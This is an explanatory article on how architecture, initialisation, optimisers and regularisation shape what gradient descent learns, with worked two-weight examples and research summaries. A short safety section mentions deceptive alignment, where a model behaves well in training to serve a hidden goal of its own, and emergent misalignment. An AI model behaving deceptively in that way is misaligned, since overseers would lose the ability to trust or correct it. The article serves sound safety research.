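# Shaping what gradient descent learns through architecture and regularisation

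## What training data leaves undecided

The examples used to train a neural network rarely determine how it will behave on inputs unlike them, because many different networks can fit the same training data and behave differently on other inputs. Which of these networks a developer gets depends on choices about the network's structure, its initial parameters, the algorithm that adjusts them, and any penalties in the training objective that favour some networks over others. AI safety researchers study these choices because they offer some influence over a model's behaviour in situations that nobody thought to include in the training data.

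A neural network consists of simple computing units joined in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting these weights using examples. The arrangement of units and connections is the network's architecture, which developers normally fix before training. Most current language models use the same architecture, the transformer.

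Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives low probability to the word fragment that actually comes next. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient, and the computer moves all the weights a little way against it:

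new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

The optimiser is the version of this rule that the developer uses. Pre-training teaches a large model general patterns from a very large body of data. Fine-tuning then starts from the pre-trained weights and continues on further data to adapt the model to a task or improve its behaviour.

Training examples come from the training distribution, which contains certain kinds of input in certain proportions. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution. Bengio and colleagues use the term "out-of-distribution failure" for a system that stops working properly when it encounters inputs, environments or tasks that were absent from training. They reserve "goal misgeneralisation" for a narrower failure, in which the system learns a goal that fits the training data but generalises wrongly to new data.

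Many networks can fit the same training data. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Gordon and desJardins's 1995 survey of the subject starts from Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", other than mere consistency with the examples. AISafety.info, an introductory AI safety site, gives the example of someone who logs their energy level for a few days, joins the dots with straight lines and extends the outermost lines in both directions. The drawing is decent near the dots, but far from them it rises or falls forever, although real energy goes up and down. Logging more days will not help, because the error comes from the rule for drawing lines.

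Part of a network's inductive bias comes from the training procedure without any added penalty, and this part goes by the name of implicit bias. Regularisation, by contrast, is a penalty or constraint that the developer adds to training in order to favour some solutions. With a penalty, training minimises

loss + λ × penalty

where the number λ is the penalty strength. Architecture contributes to inductive bias as well, since it determines which functions the network can compute at all.

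### A model with two weights

All of this is visible in a model small enough to solve by hand. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The training data consist of a single example, the input (1, 2) with target 5. With squared error, the loss is

L = (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)²

which is zero whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. That equation describes a whole line of weight pairs, all of which fit the data perfectly.

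Let the error be r = w₁ + 2w₂ − 5. The gradient of the squared error is 2r × (1, 2), so every step of gradient descent moves the weights along (1, 2), the direction of the training input. With a step size of 0.05, each step subtracts 0.1r from w₁ and 0.2r from w₂, which halves the error. Starting from (0, 0), the weights go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), and converge to (1, 2). The end point can also be calculated directly. Since the weights start at (0, 0) and only move along (1, 2), it must have the form (t, 2t), and t + 4t = 5 gives t = 1.

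If training starts at (3, 0) instead, the weights still move only along (1, 2), so they end at a point of the form (3 + t, 2t). Fitting the example requires 3 + t + 4t = 5, so t = 0.4 and training stops at (3.4, 0.8).

The starting weights affect the final weights because of the direction (2, −1), which is at right angles to the training input. Moving along it changes w₁ + 2w₂ by 2 − 2 = 0, so the loss stays the same and the gradient has no component in that direction. The final weights therefore contain as much of this direction as the starting weights did. Every perfect solution has the form (1, 2) + s × (2, −1), and the sum of its squared weights is 5 + 5s², which is smallest at s = 0. Gradient descent from zero starts with none of this direction, so it reaches the solution with s = 0. This is an implicit bias towards small weights, because nothing in the loss favours them.

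The result generalises to linear models with squared error. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) states the theorem that gradient descent converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights if there are more weights than examples, the examples are linearly independent, the fixed step size is small enough, and the starting weights are a linear combination of the training inputs (such as all zeros). The short proof in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) is the argument above with many weights instead of two. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) points out that a developer can reach every perfectly fitting linear model just by varying the starting weights.

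The developer can get a third solution by explicitly preferring the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights, |w₁| + |w₂|. Every perfect fit satisfies w₁ = 5 − 2w₂. When w₂ is between 0 and 2.5, both weights are non-negative and the sum is 5 − w₂, which falls to 2.5 as w₂ rises to 2.5. Above that, w₁ is negative and the sum is 3w₂ − 5, which rises with w₂. When w₂ is negative, the sum is 5 − 3w₂, which is more than 5. The minimum is therefore at (0, 2.5). This solution puts all the weight on the second input because a unit of weight there adds twice as much to the prediction as a unit on the first.

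| Final weights | Source | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Prediction on (1, 2) | Prediction on (2, 4) | Prediction on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Gradient descent from (0, 0) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| (3.4, 0.8) | Gradient descent from (3, 0) | 12.2 | 4.2 | 5 | 10 | 3.4 |
| (0, 2.5) | Smallest sum of absolute weights | 6.25 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

A penalty can also remove the influence of the starting point. With λ(w₁² + w₂²) added to the loss, gradient descent converges to the same weights wherever training began. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that for small λ these weights are close to the solution with the smallest sum of squares. With λ = 0.1 they are about (0.98, 1.96), which fits the training example slightly worse, predicting 4.90 instead of 5. But the starting point's influence fades slowly. At a step size of 0.05, the penalty shrinks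 the leftover (2, −1) component by only 1% per step, while the error on the training example roughly halves. Ten steps after a start at (3, 0), the training prediction has settled, but the model still predicts about 3.15 on (1, 0). Removing 99% of the leftover component takes some 460 steps, so a developer who stopped when the training loss stopped moving would get very little of the penalty's effect.

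Architecture can also determine which solution the model learns. If the developer makes both inputs share one weight w, the same training data give 3w = 5, so the only perfect fit is w = 5/3 and the prediction on (1, 0) is about 1.67.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

All three solutions in the table have zero training loss, so the loss cannot rank them. Developers usually test models on held-out examples, which they set aside and do not train on, but these may not help if they come from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose the second input in that distribution is always twice the first. Then every held-out example is a multiple of (1, 2), such as (2, 4), where each model predicts 10, and the three models agree on all of them. Their predictions differ only on inputs that break the pattern, such as (1, 0).

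D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that much of practical machine learning is underspecified, meaning that a training pipeline could return many predictors with equally good held-out scores. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. To look for it, they changed arbitrary details such as the random seed, which left held-out scores unchanged, and then ran stress tests, which evaluate behaviour that the held-out score does not measure. They did this for pipelines in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, and in every application they found models that had similar held-out scores but behaved differently under stress tests.

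D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from the more familiar failure of learning a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not where the model will be used. For example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may also have carried information missing from the rest of the image, in which case a model that ignored it would have scored worse. A developer would then have to give up some training performance to get the desired behaviour. Under pure underspecification, a good solution is already among those that tie for the best score, and the developer only has to make training select it. Changing the bias may therefore leave training performance intact, and D'Amour and colleagues read their results as a sign that it often can.

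In a recent experiment, the arbitrary choice was part of the architecture. Transformers use attention, a mechanism that sets how much each earlier word counts when the model predicts the next one, and they run it in parallel units called heads. Standard heads use softmax, a function that makes the shares of attention add up to 1, so a larger share for one word leaves less for the others. A sigmoid head scores each word independently. In *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*, Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026) trained small language models of 124 million weights with 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 sigmoid heads out of 12 in each layer. Within each of five runs, they kept the data order and starting weights the same. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

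On held-out web text from the training distribution, the all-softmax model had a perplexity of 21.26 and the all-sigmoid model 21.79 (lower is better). On scientific papers, which neither had trained for, the figures were 104.98 and 76.86. On tweets, softmax did better, with 133.65 against 152.92 for sigmoid. The held-out scores gave almost no warning of these larger differences. A developer who chose by held-out score would have kept the all-softmax model, which was the worst of the five models on seven of 15 unfamiliar kinds of text. However, these are small models, the gaps on several kinds of text were slight, and perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is quite different from how it behaves.

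More training on the same distribution does not determine how a model will perform on other data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) notes that this follows from the definition of the training objective, which averages errors over in-distribution data.

### Why the choice matters for safety

Suppose the two-weight model's output measures how readily an assistant carries out a request, x₁ records how strongly someone in authority has ordered it, and x₂ records how much it benefits the user. In training, orders and benefits always occur together. Three models that fit this data perfectly give different outputs for (1, 0), an order that doesn't benefit the user. One output is close to zero, one is moderately high, and one is exactly zero.

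The example gives no reason to think that small weights, or simple solutions generally, are safe. The absolute-value penalty led to a score of zero for the bare order only because x₂ was the larger number. If authority is recorded on a scale ten times finer, the training input becomes (10, 2) and the same penalty produces final weights of (0.5, 0), all on authority. The bare order, now (10, 0), scores 5, which is full compliance. Its score under gradient descent from zero also rises, from 1 to about 4.8, although only the units have changed. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) raises a related worry about real systems, that learning can favour a simpler, less accurate solution over an accurate and complex one. When the target is as complicated as human values, the simple alternative may be dangerous.

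Forms of this worry include emergent misalignment and deceptive alignment. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples produces a wide range of harmful behaviour. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal of its own.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made the problem part of its Alignment Project, which funds research on the risks from misaligned AI. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals: to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and to design systems that do not attempt them. Work on inductive bias mainly serves the second. AISI's *Learning Theory* says that "we only control a few dials", and lists the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the batch size (the number of examples per step), the architecture and the order and choice of data. Over millions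 of update steps, these few settings produce a system with billions of weights whose behaviour no concise theory yet predicts. One of its research questions is which choices of optimiser or architecture most strongly bias a model towards helpful or deceptive behaviour.

AISI goes further and judges that, because people cannot easily interpret the most advanced models in use, understanding and steering these biases is the most practical way to prevent deceptive generalisation. This judgement is a research bet, and the agenda lists which settings change the biases as an open problem. An answer would need to show how a setting affects the bias and how the bias affects behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

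Someone who wants to use architecture or regularisation for safety has to diagnose the default, choose a setting, set its strength and check the result. These steps are quick in the two-weight model with its original units. To diagnose the default, the developer trains from zero with no penalty and tries (1, 0). The prediction is 1, which shows that a bare order carries some force. To counter this, the developer chooses the penalty on absolute weights. Training with that penalty ends at (0, 2.5 − λ/8), so the prediction on the training example is 4.975 at λ = 0.1 and only 3 at λ = 8. From λ = 20 upwards, both weights are zero and the model is useless. At λ = 0.1 the check succeeds, since (1, 0) now gives 0. The steps are harder in a large network, because nobody can write down the set of perfect solutions or know beforehand which input will reveal the problem, as (1, 0) does here.

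## Finding out what gradient descent prefers by default

A single trial on (1, 0) showed the default preference of the two-weight model. In a large network, a developer seldom knows which trial to run, so it helps to know what gradient descent tends to prefer. Researchers have proved what it prefers in a few simple settings. In other settings, they have found preferences by training networks on data that several rules fit equally well, and more recently they have tried to measure the bias of individual training runs.

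### What theorists have proved

One rule explains both end points that gradient descent reached in the two-weight model, (1, 2) and (3.4, 0.8). On a linear model with squared error, gradient descent finds the weights w that

minimise ‖w − w₀‖² subject to fitting every training example

where w₀ stands for the starting weights and ‖·‖² for the sum of squares. In other words, it finds the nearest perfect fit. The preference for the smallest sum of squares is the case w₀ = 0.

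This rule depends on how the weights enter the model, even if the model can compute the same functions. Suppose a developer replaces w₁ with u₁² − v₁² and w₂ with u₂² − v₂², and lets gradient descent adjust the u's and v's. If all four start at the same value α, then w₁ and w₂ both start at zero, as before. With very small steps, training on the example (1, 2) with target 5 now ends at about (0.92, 2.04) when α = 1, at (0.16, 2.42) when α = 0.1, and at (0.02, 2.49) when α = 0.01. As α shrinks, the end point approaches (0, 2.5), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which the developer previously needed an explicit preference to reach. As α grows, the end point approaches (1, 2). Woodworth and colleagues proved that models of this form generally move between the two preferences as α changes.

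In classification, the model has to produce a label and not a number. Take a linear score w·x, labels y of +1 or −1, and the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y w·x)). A larger correct score always lowers this loss, so it never reaches zero. Once the model classifies every example correctly, training keeps enlarging the weights and only their direction settles. Soudry and colleagues proved that it settles on the direction of the w that solves

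minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i

The result is the boundary with the largest margin, the greatest distance to the nearest training example. The proof assumes that some linear boundary separates the two classes. If the only example is (1, 2) with label +1, the solution is (0.2, 0.4). Adding a positive example at (3, 6) doesn't change the solution, because that example lies well away from the boundary. But adding one at (2, 0) changes it to (0.5, 0.25), which puts twice as much weight on the first input as on the second. So a few unusual examples near the boundary can affect the solution more than any number of typical ones.

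Part of this carries over to networks. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *ImpMIA*, set out the version that Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Networks of ReLU units (which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise) have this property if they contain no residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and no constant terms after the first layer. Suppose such a network trains with vanishingly small steps on the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, and at some point classifies every example correctly. Its weights θ then converge in direction to a KKT point of the problem

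minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to (score of the correct class) − (score of class j) ≥ 1 for every example and every wrong class j

At a KKT point, the weights are a sum of contributions from the examples that sit exactly on the margin. In the linear case above, (0.5, 0.25) is 0.125 × (1, 2) + 0.1875 × (2, 0). The solution with the largest margin must have this form, but solutions that are not even locally optimal can have it too, so the theorem does not guarantee the largest margin. It also excludes transformers because they have residual connections. Golbari and colleagues report from experiments that the result extends in practice to other architectures.

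Gradient descent also prefers some matrices over others. The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent rows, so in a rank-one matrix every row is a multiple of a single row. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has first row (1, 2) and second row (2, ?), where the last entry is missing. The model represents the matrix as a product, W = W₂W₁, and gradient descent adjusts both factors to match the three known entries, which are compatible with any value of the fourth.

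Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) conjectured that, from a small start, gradient descent minimises the nuclear norm. This is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions. The last entry would then be 1, giving a sum of 4. If gradient descent instead approximately solves

minimise rank(W) subject to matching the known entries

the last entry is 4, because the second row is then twice the first, although the singular values now sum to 5. Li and colleagues later refuted the conjecture. They gave theoretical and experimental evidence that gradient descent from an infinitesimally small start behaves like a procedure that begins with rank one and adds rank only when the fit requires it. In the example, that procedure stops at 4. Low rank is still only a rule of thumb for what gradient descent does here, since nobody has found the exact quantity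 that it minimises.

How far this applies to practical networks is unclear. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) tracks the singular values of the weights during training in image, speech and language models. It connects their behaviour to memorisation, regularisation and grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Developers can monitor these values, but the results do not prove that such networks minimise rank.

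Many of these proofs treat training as continuous movement downhill. Real steps have a finite size, which introduces a preference of its own. Barrett and Dherin (2021) showed that gradient descent with step size η stays closer to the continuous path for a modified loss. In the notation of Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, that loss works out as

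L + (η/4) × ‖∇L‖²

where ∇L is the gradient of the original loss L. The extra term penalises steep places. In the two-weight model it equals 0.25r² at a step size of 0.05, which makes the modified loss 1.25r². Moving continuously down the original loss for the duration of one step would leave 61% of the error, and moving down the modified loss would leave 54%. The actual step leaves 50%, so the correction accounts for most of the gap.

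The gradient is zero at every perfect fit, so this term doesn't favour one perfect fit over another. In the two-weight model it only changes the speed of training, but in a nonlinear network it can also change the path, which may lead to a different solution.

### Colour or shape

These results don't predict which features of an image a classifier will use. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tests this with training sets in which several cues predict the label equally well. For example, images with the first label might all show a red square, those with the second a green ellipse, and those with the third a blue triangle. A network can reach perfect accuracy using colour or shape alone. To find out which it uses, the experimenter shows it a combination absent from training, such as a red triangle. This is the same kind of test as the input (1, 0).

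Scimeca and colleagues scored each network on all combinations of the cues, once for every cue:

accuracy for cue k = average probability, over all combinations, that the network's answer matches cue k

With three labels, a network that relies entirely on colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other feature, because shape and colour agree by chance in a third of the combinations.

The experimenters trained a plain feed-forward network, a ResNet (an image network with residual connections) and a vision transformer, each from ten random starts. Colour accuracy was close to 100% for all three. The feed-forward network and the transformer scored at chance on the other cues, while the ResNet also learned some scale, shape and orientation. When they left colour out, the networks learned scale instead.

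On photographs of faces, the preference was weaker but still consistent. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these cues fully explained their perfect accuracy on the training combinations, so the networks were probably also using something unlabelled.

This is an instance of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions or features first, or exclusively. Colour becomes a shortcut when the model meets images where colour no longer predicts the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar preference in standard image classifiers, which rely on texture and largely ignore an object's overall shape. They will label a picture of a cat as an elephant if the cat has the texture of elephant skin.

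Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference by their finding that weight settings that use colour take up far more of weight space than settings that use shape, and that the loss around them tends to be flatter. They link this to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of a cue. The explanation fits their data, but it is hard to apply to the choices that matter most for safety, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the description length of "what the user needs" compared with "what the supervisor will approve".

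### Does the preference come from training or from the architecture?

If solutions that use colour are so much more abundant, almost any search that fits the data would find one, and gradient descent would explain little of the preference for colour. Researchers have long disagreed about how much of simplicity bias comes from gradient descent. The more common view is that the bias comes from the dynamics of training, and the theorems above are the best support for this. The rival view is that the architecture already favours simple functions before training starts. The answer affects what a developer should change. It also bears on the argument that simplicity favours deceptive models, which is incomplete without an account of where the preference for simplicity comes from.

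The clearest evidence for the rival view comes from networks that nobody has trained. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a regular grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting function. One of their measures breaks the function into waves and takes the average frequency, weighted by the size f̃(k) of the wave with frequency k:

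complexity = Σ f̃(k) × k / Σ f̃(k)

A smooth function scores low and a jagged one scores high. The other two measures were the order of the polynomials needed to approximate the function and how well a standard compression algorithm shortened its list of outputs. The three measures agreed closely.

Almost all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, at any depth and with weights of any size. With other activation functions (the nonlinear operation that each unit applies), such as the hyperbolic tangent, a Gaussian or a sine, networks computed much more complex functions as depth or weight size increased. Residual connections and layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer, biased networks towards simple functions. Multiplying internal values together, as attention does, biased them towards complex ones, and width made no difference.

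Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards any frequency. With random weights, it computed functions that looked like white noise, and although gradient descent could train it, it was practically useless. If the bias towards simple functions came from gradient descent alone, this network should have done better.

They then checked whether a network's complexity before training predicts its behaviour afterwards. In one task, each image contained a handwritten digit beside a band of colour, and both the digit and the colour predicted the target number. They adjusted the preferred complexity by multiplying the input to each activation function by a constant. Networks with a low setting learned the colour more easily. Accuracy on the digit was highest at an intermediate setting and fell beyond it. In another experiment, they started gradient descent from a complex function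 in an architecture that favours simple ones, and training did not end at a complex solution. The architecture therefore seems to matter more than the function training starts from.

Language models may have the same preference. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences from untrained versions of GPT-2, an early transformer language model, using new random weights for each sequence. The sequences were fairly repetitive, and changing the activation function changed how repetitive they were. However, most of their other experiments used small networks and datasets, and they say that their findings do not invalidate earlier work on the bias of gradient descent.

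A second line of argument compares trained networks with random sampling. Imagine drawing random weights again and again until one setting happens to fit the training data. The function found in this way is a sample from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution that remains when the data have ruled out everything that does not fit. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, argues that ordinary optimisers on wide networks approximate this kind of sampling. He studies networks with true-or-false inputs and finds that the probability P(f) of drawing a function f obeys roughly

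P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f))

where K(f) is the complexity of the function. When a = 1, the bound halves with each extra bit of description. Larger random weights can push a below 1, and such networks generalise poorly. Mingard also finds that the approximation breaks down once a network starts learning features, which means reshaping its internal representation to suit the task. That is an important exception, since learning useful features is much of what developers want from a large network.

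Direct comparisons between gradient descent and random sampling have given conflicting results. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) recount in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that Chiang and colleagues found sampling about as good as gradient descent, while Peleg and Hein attributed that result to confounding factors and found sampling worse, most clearly in wide networks.

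Alexander and colleagues turned to matrix factorisation, where they could prove results. They measured error only in directions the training data give no information about, like (2, −1) in the two-weight model. As the factorisation gets wider, random sampling generalises worse, until it does no better than drawing a single set of weights without using the data. Gradient descent is known to generalise well in such problems, so its good generalisation here must come from the training procedure. As the factorisation gets deeper, however, sampling improves until it generalises perfectly.

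This refutes the strongest version of the architectural view, that any method that fits the data will do, but it does not refute Teney and colleagues. The theorem about width covers antisymmetric activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent or the sine, and networks with no activation function. The simplicity bias that Teney and colleagues describe depends most on ReLU, which is not antisymmetric. The theorem about depth is narrower still, because it assumes no activation function and normalised Gaussian weights.

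This evidence suggests that architecture sets a strong preference, which training can strengthen, weaken or replace, so a developer can't determine a network's final bias by examining it before training. A developer who wants a network to use shape should not expect changing the optimiser alone to be enough, because networks with three different architectures consistently relied on colour, and many more solutions use colour than shape.

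### Measuring the bias of a training run

Since no theorem covers a realistic training run, the alternative is to measure its bias. Rudoler and colleagues propose to do this by finding the explicit penalty that would have had the same effect. If a network's final weights minimise L + R, where R is an unknown penalty, then the two gradients must cancel at those weights:

−∇L = ∇R

Anyone with the weights and the data can compute the left-hand side. The researcher then picks a family of candidate penalties and adjusts their strengths until the right-hand side matches the left as closely as possible.

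The two-weight model illustrates this. With λ = 0.1, training ended at about (0.98, 1.96). There, −∇L is 0.196 × (1, 2) and the gradient of w₁² + w₂² is 1.96 × (1, 2), so their ratio is 0.1, the penalty strength. The same calculation works when there was no penalty. If the developer trains from (0, 0) without one and stops after three steps, at (0.875, 1.75), the ratio is about 0.71, so stopping early had the same effect as a penalty of that strength. After ten steps, the ratio falls to 0.005.

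Rudoler and colleagues tested the method on cases with known answers. In deep ReLU networks, it accurately recovered the strengths of penalties on absolute and squared weights when the penalties were of intermediate strength. It did less well when they were very weak or very strong. It reproduced the theoretical effect of early stopping in linear regression. When they replaced early stopping with a penalty estimated from a single run, training led to the same weights. They also used departures from the continuous path to check the gradient penalty of Barrett and Dherin.

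The method did much worse on dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training. A penalty on squared weights explained only a small part of the gradient, and retraining with that penalty in place of dropout did not recover the original test performance. The method only finds penalties from the family the researcher proposes, and it is poor at distinguishing penalties with similar gradients. Rudoler and colleagues warn that even a good match does not show that the penalty would reproduce the model.

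A more basic limit is that the method detects departures from following the loss, but not which of several perfect solutions gradient descent selects when it follows the loss exactly. The loss gradient is zero at both (1, 2) and (3.4, 0.8), so the estimated penalty is zero at both, although the two models behave differently on (1, 0).

That selection depends on the starting point, at least in the linear case. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measure whether this dependence persists in real networks. They multiplied the random starting weights by different factors, kept everything else the same, and compared test accuracy. They call the gap between the best and worst average accuracy "initialisation memory". Their main experiments trained a nine-layer ResNet to classify the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, with ten random seeds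 per setting. They compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, with several optimisers including Adam, which rescales the step for each weight using its recent gradients.

| Training procedure | Gap in test accuracy, batches of 16 (percentage points) | Gap in test accuracy, batches of 128 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
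| SGD, step size 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| SGD, step size 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, step size 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, step size 0.01, with a penalty on squared weights | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, step size 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

With small steps and batches of 128, SGD fitted at least 99.5% of the training examples from every starting scale, but test accuracy ranged from 85% down to about 59%. A developer who looked only at training accuracy would have missed this gap, which stayed essentially the same when training was extended from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data.

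Das and colleagues explain the pattern with a model that has two weights, a and b, and predicts their product. Continuous gradient descent never changes a² − b², so the final weights depend on the starting ones. With a finite step size η and an error of r, each step on the full data multiplies a² − b² by 1 − 4η²r². At a step size of 0.001 and an error of 1, each step removes four millionths of the difference. They estimate that the rate of forgetting is proportional to η² divided by the batch size for plain SGD, to λη for a penalty of strength λ on squared weights, and to η for Adam-like optimisers. These estimates roughly matched the rates in their networks, though the derivations assume much simpler networks.

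The choice of starting weights is therefore useful to a developer only when training is slow and lightly regularised. Under a standard, well-tuned SGD recipe, the gap vanished and test accuracy reached 94.2%, the highest in the study. Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the random initial network. That conclusion goes a little too far, because they varied only the scale of the starting weights. The architecture stays the same even after the effect of that scale disappears, and it can keep favouring simple functions throughout training. They also studied only ResNets on one small image dataset, and they name language-model training among the most pressing extensions.

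Neither method measures simplicity itself. For large image models, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, looked for a measure that would pick up small differences between versions of CLIP, a family of models that match images to text. An existing measure gradually blends one image into another and records how much the model's output fluctuates along the way. Chang and colleagues point out that a simple function with large outputs can fluctuate as much as a complicated one. Their alternative splits each image into coarse patterns (low frequencies), fine detail (high frequencies) and a band in between, and blends one band at a time. They then compute

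simplicity bias = sensitivity to low frequencies / sensitivity to high frequencies

To test the measure, they simplified the models using known methods, smoothing the activation function in ResNets and reducing the scale of layer normalisation in vision transformers. As they smoothed a 50-layer ResNet, the ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, almost entirely because the model became less sensitive to fine detail. The older measure stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. In a vision transformer, the ratio rose from 2.64 to 3.31. In the 101-layer ResNet, it dipped from 0.64 to 0.58 partway through before rising to 1.34.

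Whether a higher ratio was better depended on the purpose. Models with a stronger simplicity bias coped better with images from unfamiliar distributions, while more complex models held up better against images that an attacker had altered to fool them. A developer would have to decide which of these failures matters more before choosing whether to raise or lower the ratio.

The ratio also measures only one kind of simplicity. In Scimeca and colleagues' experiment, colour is a low-frequency feature, but so is the broad outline of a large shape, so the ratio can't show which of the two a model favours. To find out, the developer still has to separate the two cues and test the model on images where they conflict.

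## Choosing an architecture to favour some features over others

When such a test shows that a network relies on the wrong feature, the developer can try an architecture that makes the right one easier to learn. A function is easy for an architecture to learn if many ordinary settings of the weights compute it, and hard if training has to find many weights separately, match them to each other precisely or make them very large. There are also functions an architecture cannot represent at all. For example, the two-weight model could not represent the solution (1, 2) once both inputs had to share one weight.

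### Sharing weights across positions

Convolutional networks, for example, process images using layers that slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the results, so the output is large where the pixels match the filter's pattern. Using the same weights at every position builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

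A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 pixels in all. A 3 × 3 filter fits in 26 × 26 = 676 positions on it, so the layer has 676 outputs. The number of weights depends on how many pixels each output is connected to and whether the outputs share weights.

| Layer | Each output depends on | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | All 784 pixels, with its own weights | 676 × 784 = 529,984 |
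| Local, without sharing | Nine pixels, with its own weights | 676 × 9 = 6,084 |
| Convolutional | Nine pixels, with shared weights | 9 |

The fully connected layer can compute everything the convolutional layer can, but only if most of its weights are zero and the same nine values repeat 676 times. Nothing in gradient descent pushes the weights towards that pattern.

Suppose that in the two-weight model x₁ measures how strongly a pattern appears on the left of an image and x₂ how strongly it appears on the right. The only training example is (1, 0) with target 5. With separate weights, gradient descent from zero ends at (5, 0), and the model predicts 0 when the pattern moves to the right. With one shared weight, gradient descent ends at w = 5, and the model predicts 5 whichever side the pattern is on.

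The assumption that a feature's position doesn't matter can also be wrong. A loop at the bottom of a handwritten digit suggests a 6 and a loop at the top suggests a 9, and a model that only adds up a loop filter's responses can't tell them apart. Practical networks keep the responses arranged by position, so later layers can still use that information.

*What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) summarises the theory by saying that weight sharing and locality break a symmetry of the learning algorithm. A fully connected network with random starting weights learns equally well, on average, if someone scrambles the pixels of every image in the same way. Unlike a convolutional network, it therefore doesn't favour patterns made of neighbouring pixels.

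### Changing only the activation function

The ResNets that relied on colour in Scimeca and colleagues' experiment are convolutional networks, so convolution doesn't determine whether a network relies on colour or shape. The developer can also influence this through the activation function. The *Neural Redshift* experiments linked much of the preference for simple functions to ReLU. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by learning new activation functions for particular datasets.

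The learned activation function is a chain of straight segments defined by about 50 points, spaced evenly between −5 and 5. Each point's height is adjustable, so the function can be smooth, jagged or wavy. Two nested loops set the heights. The inner loop trains a network from random weights while the activation function stays fixed. The outer loop measures that network's loss on validation data, which the inner loop did not train on, and adjusts the heights to lower it. Each round uses new starting weights and a new split of the data so that the function does not specialise to one network. The resulting function is fixed and can replace ReLU in an ordinary training run.

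Teney and colleagues made collages to test whether this could change which feature a network uses. Each collage joined a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset to a photograph from CIFAR-10, with ten classes in total. In the training collages, both tiles predicted the label. In one test set, only the digit predicted the label, and the photograph came from a random class. In another, these roles were swapped. The networks were fully connected, with one layer of 32 units.

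With ReLU, the network relied on the digit. When only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was no better than chance (10%). Teney and colleagues then learned two activation functions, one with validation collages in which only the digit was informative and one with validation collages in which only the photograph was. Each function shifted the network's reliance towards the corresponding tile, although the training collages and the rest of the architecture stayed the same.

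The change was only partial. Accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a model trained on unambiguous photographs, and with enough training the network went back to relying mainly on the digits, so a developer would have to stop training early to keep the benefit. Teney and colleagues say that activation functions can steer shortcut learning but do not completely prevent it. The effect was clearer when they also limited how much each layer could stretch its input, since the size of the weights also affects the preferred complexity. It was less clear when they replaced the photographs with images of house numbers.

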